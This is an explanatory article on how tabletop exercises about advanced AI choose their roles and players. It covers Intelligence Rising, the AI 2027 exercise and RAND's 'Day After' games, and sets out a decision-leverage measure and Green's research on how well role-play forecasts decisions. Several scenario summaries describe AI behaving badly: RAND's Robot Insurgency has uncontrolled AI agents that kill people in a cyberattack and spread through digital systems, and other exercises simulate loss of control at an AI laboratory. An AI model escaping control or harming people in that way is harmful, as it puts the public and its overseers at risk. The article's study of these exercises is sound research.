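# Player Casting in Tabletop Exercises About AI Transitions

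## What an AI tabletop exercise is and what casting decides

A tabletop exercise is a guided session in which people in assigned roles discuss and decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. Armies and emergency services used this format long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. Researchers have run exercises about advanced AI since about 2017. Participants play presidents, ministers and company heads, and in some versions one participant plays the AI.

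In an exercise designed at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the story can open in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that can do the job of a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. The facilitator reads this out, and the players have about half an hour to respond. Suppose the company's chief executive privately offers the US president early access for the government in exchange for light regulation. Meanwhile, the player for China tells the facilitator in private that China will try to steal the model. When time is up, everyone commits to their actions. The facilitator lets the deal stand, decides that the theft could go either way, and rolls dice for it, and the theft succeeds. The facilitator then describes the world two months later, with a second copy of the AI running in China, and the next turn begins from there.

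The opening situation, the half-hour turns and the dice come from *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. The deal and the theft are invented examples of ordinary moves. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) lists negotiation, lobbying and espionage among the actions players tried in a different game.

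The facilitator runs the session, presents events and plays everyone in the world who has no player. On the Montréal page, this role is called "Reality". Facilitators also adjudicate, which means deciding what an action causes, and they do so by judgement, fixed rules, dice or some mixture. Casting means choosing which actors have a role in the exercise and which people play them.

Many of these exercises are wargames, simulations of conflict or competition in which people's decisions affect what happens. Avin and colleagues trace wargames to late eighteenth-century Prussia, where two teams competed on a board; later designers added diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations. The exercises also derive from emergency drills. The EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* entry defines the term as an informal meeting in which members of an emergency team talk through their own roles and responses.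 Such a drill hardly needs casting, because participants such as the fire chief play themselves. An exercise about the arrival of superhuman AI does need it, because the president of the United States will not take part and nobody knows for certain which other actors will matter.

### Three families of exercise

*Intelligence Rising* is the oldest of the three main families. In 2017, Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined a three-person role-play about AI futures that "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of ways to think about the future of AI, from novels to expert polls, Avin (2024) found an unmet need for realistic role-play games, and says this finding led directly to *Intelligence Rising*. For the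 first two years, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator worked out the results. By 2019, after more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants, the team had begun to test a structured version with fixed characters and rules for AI research. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022. A typical session now has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, and each round covers two years.

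The game is mainly for teaching. CSER wants to give policy teams and students lessons from research on AI governance, study how they think about the subject, and make radically transformative AI "feel more plausible" to them. This is the most advanced level of AI in the game, with effects comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. An exercise built to persuade people that a future could happen is a poor way to find out whether it will. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, that he hoped to bring the game to the Trump administration to help officials see the need for coordination. The team also uses the game for research. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on its facilitators' experiences for a 2025 article in the journal *Futures*.

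The AI Futures Project produced "AI 2027", a forecast in story form in which AI systems speed up research on their own successors until superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Its tabletop exercise lets players change how that story unfolds. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a dozen people around a conference table, including players in the roles of US president and chief of staff, and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI. At first, AI capabilities advanced at the forecast's pace regardless of what the players did. Each 30-minute round represented a few months.

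The purpose here is exploration. The Montréal page tells players to aim for realism and build the most plausible future they can. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* reports that players found the exercise useful for building their own models of how AI will go. It also describes a planned online version in which language models would play the other characters and, eventually, millions of people could take part. A blog guide, *AI 2027 — A Teaching Walkthrough*, notes that the forecasters drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises when they wrote "AI 2027". That story now supplies the starting point and speed of new sessions, so a session that resembles it is weak evidence that the forecast is right.

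RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, runs the third family, the "Day After" games. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can perform any intellectual task at least as well as a human, and they begin after a crisis has broken out. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours without preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack through vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. An expert briefed them, they asked questions, and they argued over what to recommend to the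 president, whom nobody played. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through digital systems worldwide.

RAND uses these sessions to prepare for crises. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to handle mainly in advance, and that policy will more likely develop in response to incidents. Notetakers therefore record which questions the players struggle with and which capabilities and plans they wish they had. RAND's Rich Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". He counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the programme's first year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now lists the total as in the hundreds.

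The scenarios vary a good deal. In the one described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months while an American company claims to have it already. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Exercises have also been held outside Washington. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played members of a Cabinet. In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI companies were doing their own worst-case planning.

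Two of the families, *Intelligence Rising* and the RAND games, cite the same 1996 essay by Edward Parson on what one can learn from a game. In Avin and colleagues' summary, role-play suits a problem when the key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents, when their options are poorly known, and when many complex organisations may have to work together. The arrival of advanced AI seems to meet these conditions, though the first is less straightforward than it looks, as discussed below.

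### What casting decides

An early, unstructured session of *Intelligence Rising* in Cambridge had three players, who played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a population kept mostly content by a universal basic income, and a Chinese plan to settle 10,000 people on Mars. AGI came up in a news item, in which multiple sources confirmed to the *New York Times* that somebody had developed it. Their confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

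No player decided to build AGI as a company head might have, because nobody played a company. Avin and colleagues explain that the facilitator determined technological progress and the effects of the three presidents' actions. In the structured version, two players run Alphabet, Google's parent company, and decide each turn how much research talent to assign to which technology. Building AGI is therefore a player decision in that version, but part of the background in the game with three presidents. Anyone who compared the two records to learn whether companies or governments steer AI would mostly learn which roles each game included.

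It matters who plays each role, as well as which roles are included. The *Intelligence Rising* briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, tell players to act as their character might, which assumes that they know how. Avin and colleagues found that most players had some idea of what a US president cares about or can do, but that this was not true of technology chief executives or the heads of AI laboratories. A player who does not know a laboratory head's options will use fewer of them.

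### Decision leverage

To ask who could really steer an AI transition, one needs a measure that does not depend on titles. Decision leverage is how much the chance of an outcome changes when one actor chooses differently and the others respond. Write O for the outcome, i for the actor, and a and b for two choices open to that actor. Then

**L(i, O) = max | P(O if i chooses a) − P(O if i chooses b) |**

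where the maximum runs over all pairs of choices open to i, and everyone else reacts to each choice as they actually would. The value lies between 0, where nothing the actor can do makes a difference, and 1, where the actor alone settles the matter.

In an invented example, a president can order a pause in AI development, do nothing, or subsidise the leading company. The chance of losing control of an AI system is 20 per cent with a pause, 45 per cent if the president does nothing, and 50 per cent with a subsidy. The president's leverage over that outcome is 0.30, the difference between the highest and lowest risk. If the company would respond to a pause by carrying on in secret, the risk with a pause might instead be 45 per cent. Leverage would then fall to 0.05, although the president's office, legal powers and options are unchanged. Most of what people call power in this setting depends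 on how the others respond.

Leverage always concerns a particular outcome, so an actor may have a lot of leverage over whether a treaty gets signed but almost none over whether it works. The values also need not add up to 1 across actors. If a treaty needs two signatures and each country would sign as long as the other did, each has a leverage of 1 over whether it gets signed. If one country would refuse whatever happened, the other has none. An actor can also have high leverage without knowing which option leads to which outcome. Finally, leverage depends on which choices count as "open to" the actor. A president who could start a nuclear war has high leverage over nearly everything, so the measure is only informative if it is limited to choices the actor might realistically make.

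In-game leverage is the same quantity inside the exercise, where the probabilities come partly from the rules and the facilitator. Avin and colleagues report that the results of actions in their unstructured games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". An American player who imposes export controls on chips has a strong lever if the facilitator believes such controls work and a weak one if the facilitator is sceptical, even though the real United States is the same in both cases. RAND's format is an extreme case. Its staff write both turns of the scenario beforehand, so the players' recommendations in the first turn cannot alter the attack they hear about in the second, and their in-game leverage over that attack is zero. This is a sensible design for finding out what officials would want to know, but it doesn't show how much a real Principals Committee could do.

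Casting affects an actor's leverage in the game before the facilitator does. A player gives the actor a decision to make in every round. Without a player, the actor makes no choices of its own, so it has no leverage that anyone could observe.

The central difficulty with using these exercises to learn who could steer is that casting a human role assumes the person in it will have something to decide. All three families proceed by turns, and in each turn the facilitator asks people in human roles what they decide or recommend. If the designers cast a president, they have already assumed that a president will have decisions to make. That assumption may hold, but it could fail if, by the later rounds, AI systems draft the options, run the agencies and carry out the orders. A real president might then go on signing papers with leverage close to zero, while the president in the game still gets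 half an hour to think and a table of people waiting for the answer.

Avin and colleagues deliberately gave players powerful roles because they wanted them to face hard decisions "from a position of power". They list as one of the game's shortcomings that it leaves out marginalised actors and the more detached viewpoints that would reveal systemic causes. Adler writes that each participant in the AI Futures session had been selected to play a character with influence over AI. Parson's first condition, that a game suits the problem only if the outcome depends on what the agents decide, rests on the same assumption. If most of the deciding agents turn out to be AI systems, the condition may still hold, but a mostly human cast would be wrong for the game.

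A player can take a turn without affecting the outcome. The facilitator can rule that the president's order fails, and human players do lose these games, as the three people in Oxford did in 2017. Human roles therefore do not guarantee a good ending, but they do affect how players explain it. RAND's facilitators close by asking players to reassess their first responses and, in some runs, to work out what could have prevented the crisis. Players who look back in this way over a game made of human decisions will nearly always find one to blame. But the same ending can occur because the humans chose badly or because their choices had stopped mattering. To tell which, players would need to know what would have happened if somebody had chosen differently, and a single session does not show that.

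## Which actors are given a role and which are left out

Players of *Intelligence Rising* run two states and two technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 games in which the states were the United States and China and the companies were established giants such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu. Several people can share a side, and CSER describes elected officials playing with their AI advisers and chief executives with their executive teams.

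The AI Futures Project's exercise covers more kinds of actor, with fewer people for each. In the session that Adler joined, the president had a chief of staff, but one man represented the whole AI safety community. Other sessions have included Europe. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance lists a leading AI company's management and its safety team as separate roles, and adds one for the press and public. RAND's Robot Insurgency, by contrast, seats every player on a single government committee.

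| Exercise | Players act for | No player acts for |
|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising*, structured version | The United States, China, two technology companies | Congress, courts, voters, start-ups, other countries |
| AI Futures exercise, Montréal session | The US government, the leadership and safety team of one AI company, China, the press and public, the AIs | Other AI companies, other countries |
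| RAND, Robot Insurgency | Members of the US Principals Committee | The president, AI companies, other governments, the AI agents |
| RAND, European exercises | Members of a national Cabinet | The AI developer, criminals, allied governments |

Every list of roles includes a national government. This is weak evidence that governments will matter most, because the designers chose roles to suit their purposes. Avin and colleagues chose theirs to explore questions such as how relations between the United States and China affect which technologies get developed, and how far states will pay for the damage done by companies they back. RAND wants to know what officials would need in a crisis, so its participants play officials.

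Players still discuss the missing actors. Smith and colleagues report that players in Robot Insurgency noticed how much AI talent sits in private companies, and thought the government might need partnerships with AI laboratories. It would also need information from the owners of the affected networks. In the European exercises, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional model from a state-funded developer. Shamir and colleagues found that the government side had to rely on the developer's own risk assessment and whatever else it chose to share. A real developer in that position could bargain, stall or mislead, and ministers would have to respond. Nobody played the developer, so it could do only what the designers had written for it. The sessions therefore showed that the government depended on companies, but not how companies would use that dependence.

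RAND has since widened the range of people it invites. *Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026), by Shenk, Girven and colleagues, draws on 26 games of the scenarios "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", with participants from government, business and civil society. But participants from business do not necessarily play business roles. In some RAND sessions, participants play members of the National Security Council, so an executive playing a cabinet secretary contributes knowledge of companies but makes decisions for the government. In others, participants have no character and draw on their own experience.

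### Why *Intelligence Rising* has so few roles

*Intelligence Rising* started with a much longer list of possible roles. Avin and colleagues called it an open research question which organisations will matter for the future of AI, and mentioned artists, environmentalists and criminals among the candidates. Over about 30 early games, they tried roles in armed forces, diplomatic services and health departments, in robotics and weapons companies, in universities, advocacy groups and think tanks, and in the EU and the UN. The first structured version had eight characters in four organisations. The two states each had a president and a defence minister, and Tencent and Alphabet each had a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory.

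Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain in a footnote why they left some actors out. In early trials with extra teams, actors that neither did advanced AI research nor had direct power to govern it had few actions to take and little effect on the game.

That is a good reason in a teaching game, because someone with nothing to do for four hours will not learn much, and every extra player makes the session harder to run. Among n players, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might strike a private deal: 6 pairs for four players, 28 for eight and 780 for forty. The facilitator has to work out the consequences of any deals they make.

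The footnote is harder to treat as a finding about the world, partly because the shortage of actions may come from the rules and the players. In the structured game, much of a turn consists of assigning research talent to technologies. A trade union has no AI researchers to assign, so most of its turn would be empty, however much a real union might do. In the earlier free-form games, a union could have tried anything, but only if its player knew what unions can do. Many players didn't know what even technology executives can do.

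In the free-form games, facilitators judged what each action achieved and tried to keep their rulings sound by following research on AI and AI strategy. If that research covers states and laboratories more than unions or churches, the rulings will tend to favour states and laboratories.

The size of the cast also affects how much an advocacy group can achieve. Such a group gets most of its influence by persuading others, such as legislators, judges, newspapers or a company's staff. If none of these has a player, the group has to persuade the facilitator, or a president and a chief executive who are busy with each other. Designers who add an advocacy group to a small cast and see it achieve nothing have tested it without the people it works through.

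The designers began with a wide cast and narrowed it after seeing games, so they did not simply assume that only states and large companies count. Religion, new social movements and unrest over inequality all came up in at least one early session. But Avin and colleagues say the free-form scenarios varied so much that patterns were difficult to identify. Any judgement from those games that some roles had little effect therefore rests on the facilitators' impressions of sessions that were hard to compare.

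Leaving an actor out also distorts the leverage of those who remain, because decision leverage depends on how everyone else responds. Suppose a company can release a risky AI system or hold it back, and the chance of a serious accident is 40 per cent with a release and 10 per cent without. If nobody can interfere, the company's leverage over the accident is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. Now add state prosecutors who would sue to block the release and win half the time. The risk after a decision to release falls to 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25, and the company's leverage falls to 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. A game without the prosecutors would therefore show the company with twice its actual leverage.

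If the company decides to release, the prosecutors also have a leverage of 0.15, since suing lowers the risk from 0.40 to 0.25. By leaving out the prosecutors, the designers would have cut an actor with as much influence as the company. A facilitator can allow for this by ruling that courts sometimes block releases, but has to guess how often.

### The Warsaw game

One session came close to testing what happens when many players represent actors outside the AI industry. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play an animal-welfare adaptation of the AI Futures exercise. They took roles in governments, AI laboratories, livestock companies, makers of alternative proteins, advocacy groups, funding bodies and the media. The scenario began in January 2029, when China introduced an AI-assisted system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa.

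The advocates campaigned against the system in several African regions, attempted an undercover investigation in China, and formed a coalition of welfare and rights groups, but little of it worked. The campaigns hardly affected consumers, who had plenty of cheap chicken available. In the first round, the US government banned cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells) by executive order, and the American industry froze. Rights advocates organised a strike of vegan employees at a major AI company over the use of its technology in animal farming, and the strike briefly succeeded. After American laboratories announced AGI, the company no longer needed the strikers, and the government ordered it to fire them. As in the organisers' earlier runs, the game ended with the United States and China heading towards war and animal welfare pushed aside.

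This appears to support and even strengthen the footnote, since these players had a lot to do and still changed little. But the support isn't independent, because the organisers took the exercise from the AI Futures Project, along with its focus on an AI race between two great powers. One participant described the animal organisations as badly underprepared and doubted that any had worked out a proper strategy, so some of their weakness may have come from poor play. The organisers also said that next time they would make players direct more of their actions at animals and fewer at the AI race. If they can change the balance that way, the advocates' low influence was partly the organisers' design choice.

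The advocates also had too little time. Participants felt that ordinary campaigning could not mature over four rounds. A round of *Intelligence Rising* covers two years, which is enough for an election campaign and for many lawsuits, but a round of the AI Futures exercise covers only one to three months. Actors who work slowly will look weak in the AI Futures exercise, however much power they have over a decade. They would also be weak in reality if AI progress is that fast, but the speed is an assumption of the game.

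The advocates did have some influence over whether their own organisations survived. Their coalition kept groups going after major funders paused support for some of them. AI company employees who sympathised with animals became very rich and gave hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because funders had befriended them early. Someone who recorded only whether animals ended up better off would miss this influence.

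### One player for a whole government

Casting "the United States" as a role risks treating a government as one person who weighs the options and picks the best. The political scientist Graham Allison objected to explaining governments' behaviour this way in a 1969 article on the Cuban missile crisis and then in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). He offered two other models. In one, a government's actions are the output of large organisations following their routines. In the other, they result from bargaining among officials who want different things, and may be something none of them intended.

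In one of Allison's examples, President Kennedy considered a limited air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The US Air Force told him it could not guarantee that the strike would destroy them all. Its planners had worked from an existing plan for a much larger attack and had classed the missiles as mobile. Kennedy's group turned towards a blockade. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts reviewed the estimate and concluded that a limited strike would probably succeed. Kennedy made the decision, but the Air Force's habits had helped determine which options he thought he had.

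A game in which one person plays the United States leaves out the organizations within its government. The player thinks of an option, chooses it and announces it, and no air force supplies a misleading estimate. Unless the facilitator intervenes, an order is carried out as soon as the player announces it.

Some designers split a government into several roles. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes the institute's own simulation, in which participants played US departments and agencies, among other roles, and had to coordinate over a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. In *No Man's Land*, an eight-player game from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, the president has to answer to voters and envisions a government without humans. The official in charge of the federal budget is devoted to that vision, while a defence official finds politicians'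 agendas bizarre.

RAND's Principals Committee resembles Allison's bargaining model, because each player represents the interests and responsibilities of a different post. It captures less of his organisational model, because the committee discusses courses of action that its staffs present, but nobody plays the staffs. Players therefore cannot find out how a department's habits shaped those options.

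With a fixed number of players, representing more organisations leaves fewer people for each. Twelve players can represent twelve organisations with one person each, or four organisations with three people each. RAND casts all its players as officials of one government, so it can show those officials disagreeing but cannot show another government responding.

Companies have internal politics as well. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. A single player in the role of OpenAI could not have had that crisis, but it can happen in a game that has separate roles within the company or a facilitator who allows for it. During one AI Futures session, a power struggle broke out inside an American laboratory, and it began to matter who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system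 prompt, the standing instructions an AI system receives. In the eight-character version of *Intelligence Rising*, Avin and colleagues saw alliances form between the heads of AI laboratories. With one player per company, nobody could make such an alliance without the chief executive's agreement.

Two roles can also behave as one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that the Chinese state and its technology company often acted together, so the game had closer to three sides than four. Chinese companies may well follow the state that closely, but the game can't confirm it, because players who believe it will act accordingly whether or not it is true.

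*Intelligence Rising* represents Congress and the courts through a check that some actions must pass, and it settles elections with dice. These institutions can affect the game, but nobody plays them strategically. Congress cannot hold hearings, offer a deal or change its mind after an accident. No player represents the voters either, even though Gruetzemacher told Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that one of the biggest variables in the game tends to be who holds power in the United States.

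Giving voters a player would be hard, though, because one person can represent a president much better than a public. *The Endgame*, a game for about 40 people that D. Scott Phoenix previewed in Berkeley, includes OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese government, and gives three players each to "Capital" and "The Public". *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* criticises it for treating all these actors as uniform modules. The criticism seems right, because a company can carry out an agreement it signs, but if the three players representing the public promise that there will be no riots, no real person or group could keep that promise.

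Adler's session has the same difficulty with the AI safety community, which one player represents. The real community includes people who work at AI companies and people who want those companies to stop. A single player settles that disagreement privately and can then commit everyone at once, which makes the community look more united than it is and exaggerates its influence. But casting one player among a dozen also understates that influence, because the real community has thousands of people who might act in many places at the same time. Nobody can tell from a single session which error is larger.

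### The lists against events

The history of AI since the first games is a rough check on whether they included the right actors. By that check, the companies were the weakest part of the cast in *Intelligence Rising*. They were Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu, all of them already large, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that they missed the role of start-ups. By March 2025, according to Axios, the company teams were firms like OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Google was a team the organisers could add if more players turned up.

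The mistake may not affect the games' lessons about racing, because whoever runs the company has to divide researchers between projects and decide how much to spend on safety, and the pressure to race is similar under either name. It probably does undermine lessons about who can enter the race, since a fixed list of companies rules out newcomers from the start. In the early structured games, a few players worked around the rules and founded new organisations during play.

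Other actors also took action in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

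The employees who signed the letter are hard to place in *Intelligence Rising*. Its rules treat AI company staff as "talent" that players assign to projects and poach from one another, so staff cannot act on their own by, for example, signing a letter. The safety team in the Montréal list is a closer match, although the signatories came from more than one part of the industry. If the Warsaw facilitators were right that such employees have influence only while their companies still need them, including them would matter most when a game covers the years before AGI.

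The state attorneys general do not fit the role of the United States. They can sue a company whether or not the president approves, but a player who runs the whole country and wants its AI companies to win would have no reason to sue one. This is another example of the single-actor problem, since different parts of government openly pursue different policies.

A letter and a set of lawsuits show that these people can act, but not that they have the leverage to change what the companies or the federal government do. The lawsuits may also take years. In an exercise with rounds of one to three months, a suit that a player files in the first round could easily still be undecided when the session ends.

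## Who plays the roles and how closely they decide as the real people would

Players in tabletop exercises rarely hold the jobs of the people they play. A student might play the president, or a think-tank analyst might play the Treasury secretary. The results therefore depend partly on whether the players decide roughly as the real people would.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the players in the 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* they reviewed, run from September 2020 to July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk, and had 20 to 60 players who had not met before. Existing groups arranged the other 38 for their own members, usually with 8 to 12 players.

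| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

At least 19 of the 43 games were for students or trainees, and the list has no category for governments. Of all the games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, 7 in the United States, 3 in Belgium, 2 in Sweden, 1 in France, 1 in Singapore and 8 online. The facilitators found players through word of mouth and describe them as mostly young, well educated and affluent.

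The players also knew a lot about AI. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training for such work, and in 14 more, at least a couple of players were working or training in the field. In total, 39 of the 43 games (91 per cent) included players with some expertise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this made the play more realistic. It probably did for the company roles, since people who work on AI know what a laboratory can do. It is less clear that it helped with the role of president, since real presidents spend most of their time on other things and may know less about AI than the people playing them.

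RAND's players were closer to government, but not as close as the setting suggests. Smith and colleagues report what kinds of people played in each of the four runs of Robot Insurgency. "Principals" here means current or former holders of senior posts, such as deputy secretaries.

| Run | Principals | Government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | All players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
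| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 seats, but the mix of players varied widely between runs. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, most of them junior, while in the fourth every player had worked in government.

Comparing those two runs is the closest this literature comes to testing whether it matters who plays, but Smith and colleagues mostly pool the results. They report that players in all four runs argued over who was behind the attack, worried about further attacks, and doubted that the government could shut down so many machines at once. Junior analysts and former senior officials therefore struggled with the same problems. Players in only two runs chose to discuss how the public would react, and Smith and colleagues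 don't say which two. If those were the runs with the most officials, it would suggest that people who have held office notice things that analysts miss.

The officials who came also differed from a real Principals Committee, which would include people who had never given AI much thought. RAND began with people whose offices dealt with AI policy, added people from agencies with national security duties, and then invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI.

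RAND asks its players for only "light roleplay". They represent the interests of a post, such as secretary of state, but need not stick to them or imitate anyone who has held it. The sessions therefore show what these particular people would advise if they held the post, rather than what the real officeholder would do.

The other RAND exercises had a similar mix of players or a more senior one. Shenk and colleagues describe the 119 participants in the virus scenario as senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. Shamir and colleagues had 15 to 20 senior officials in each of their three European sessions. Such officials know what ministers are told and what they sign, though they have never had to face voters or hold a party together. Across the programme, Girven counts more than 1,400 player hours in the first 52 runs, or about 700 seats at two hours a session. Policymakers,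 researchers, technologists and industry leaders filled those seats.

### Playing somebody else

The best evidence on how well players portray their characters comes from the *Intelligence Rising* facilitators, who watched hundreds of people play. They noticed that many players, most of them American or European, were much more comfortable playing Western roles than the Chinese government or a Chinese AI company, and that more confident players were not clearly more accurate.

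It is hard to see how the facilitators could have judged accuracy in the Chinese case. They could compare the players only with their own idea of a Chinese leader, and all three facilitators lived in Britain or the United States.

They were better at playing American presidents. The game has a US election every two turns, so a team that has played a Democratic president for four years may suddenly have to play a Republican, or the reverse. Even American players were not good at switching quickly. An easy remedy is to have a second player ready to take over if the other party wins.

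The difficulty of switching roles weakens one of the game's better-known findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and international agreements, and tended to end badly for the world. They also saw players portray the new Republican president in very different ways, and took this as a sign of real uncertainty about what such a president would do. They may be right, but British students given ten minutes to become a Republican administration would also produce a wide range of portrayals, including some caricatures.

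A player's profession also affects how they play a role. People with a technical background focused on research breakthroughs, while people from policy or business focused on governance and markets. If an engineer plays Alphabet in one game and a management consultant plays it in the next, the company may behave differently only because the player changed.

However, players did not simply act out their own opinions. Many came from circles where people worry about AI safety, and in almost every game at least one side championed it. Yet no team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI ever held back because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The pressure that overrode the players' own beliefs might be the same one a real company would feel, or it might come from the game's victory conditions.

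### What a finding about "China" is about

The games produced a favourable picture of China. Its players acted fairly rationally and consistently to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and were at least as careful about AI safety as the players of the US government. Both governments behaved more responsibly than the companies. When China won the race, the safety risks were often as low as the players could get them. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

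A mostly Western group of AI-literate people played the Chinese government. The rules helped them act consistently, because the American side faced elections and sometimes an extra check for opposition in Congress, while China faced neither. As with the closeness between Chinese companies and the state, players who believed China was steady and careful would have portrayed it that way whether or not that was accurate. The finding is therefore very weak evidence about whether a Chinese lead in AI would be tolerable.

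A game in which American officials play both sides still has some use because it can reveal what they believe about China, and real American officials will also act on such beliefs. For instance, if American officials playing China always cheat on a treaty, the real treaty faces a problem in Washington whatever China intends.

To learn about China itself, designers would need groups of Chinese players, ideally people who have worked in China's government or technology companies, to play the same scenario as Western groups. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like to see games in other parts of the world for similar reasons.

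### Whether role-play predicts real decisions

Forecasting researchers have tested whether people in assigned roles make the same decisions as the real parties to a conflict. Kesten Green did the most thorough work. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), he used six real conflicts, including a nurses' strike, a pay dispute in American football and an argument among British Steel's managers over whether to buy new plants. He disguised most of them and gave every participant a short list of possible decisions that included the real one.

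Some participants, mostly university students, role-played. Each read a description of one role and then of the conflict. They formed groups with one person for each role, negotiated, often for up to an hour, and recorded the group's decision. Other people read the same material and predicted the outcome without role-playing. Green also wrote to 558 game theorists, experts in the mathematics of strategic choice, and 21 of them sent predictions.

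In total, 933 people produced 158 role-play forecasts, and 64 per cent of these matched the real decision. Game theorists were right in 37 per cent of 99 forecasts and people using unaided judgement in 28 per cent of 207. Picking at random from the lists would have been right 27 per cent of the time. These percentages are averages across the six conflicts.

Critics replied that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts that seemed to suit game theorists. He dropped one of the original six, about a drug company's board deciding what to do about a harmful product, because the board's opponents had no part in it. It happened to be the only conflict in which the game theorists had beaten the role-players, by 84 per cent to 76. The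 table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the remaining eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football pay dispute | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
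| British Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in every conflict. If it were no better than asking game theorists, the chance of its beating them eight times out of eight would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.004. Yet when Green asked 77 people before some of his talks how accurate each method would be, their median guess was higher for game theorists (50 per cent) than for role-playing novices (40 per cent).

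Green acknowledges that eight conflicts is a small sample. The groups of role-players also had longer to consider the problem than many of the people who predicted alone, but the extra time does not seem to explain the difference. Game theorists who spent at least 40 minutes on a forecast were right 30 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those who spent less.

### Whether the player has to resemble the character

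Green's role-players were nearly all students, and their success suggests that a player need not be much like the character. Matching players to roles by aptitude also seems to have made little difference in the 2002 experiments. In 8 of the 17 groups that played British Steel, Green asked for natural leaders to play the chairman and cast people who were good with numbers as finance director or chief planner. Five of these 8 groups reached the real decision, as did 5 of the 9 groups without such casting.

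For the nurses' strike, Green also recruited ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators, and put them in two groups. The students usually reached a settlement within an hour. The professionals were still negotiating after an hour and a half, when he asked them to stop. Both groups then said that the talks would have ended in the agreement that the real parties had reached. Two groups are too few to support a firm conclusion, but here experience changed how the negotiation went without changing where the players thought it was heading.

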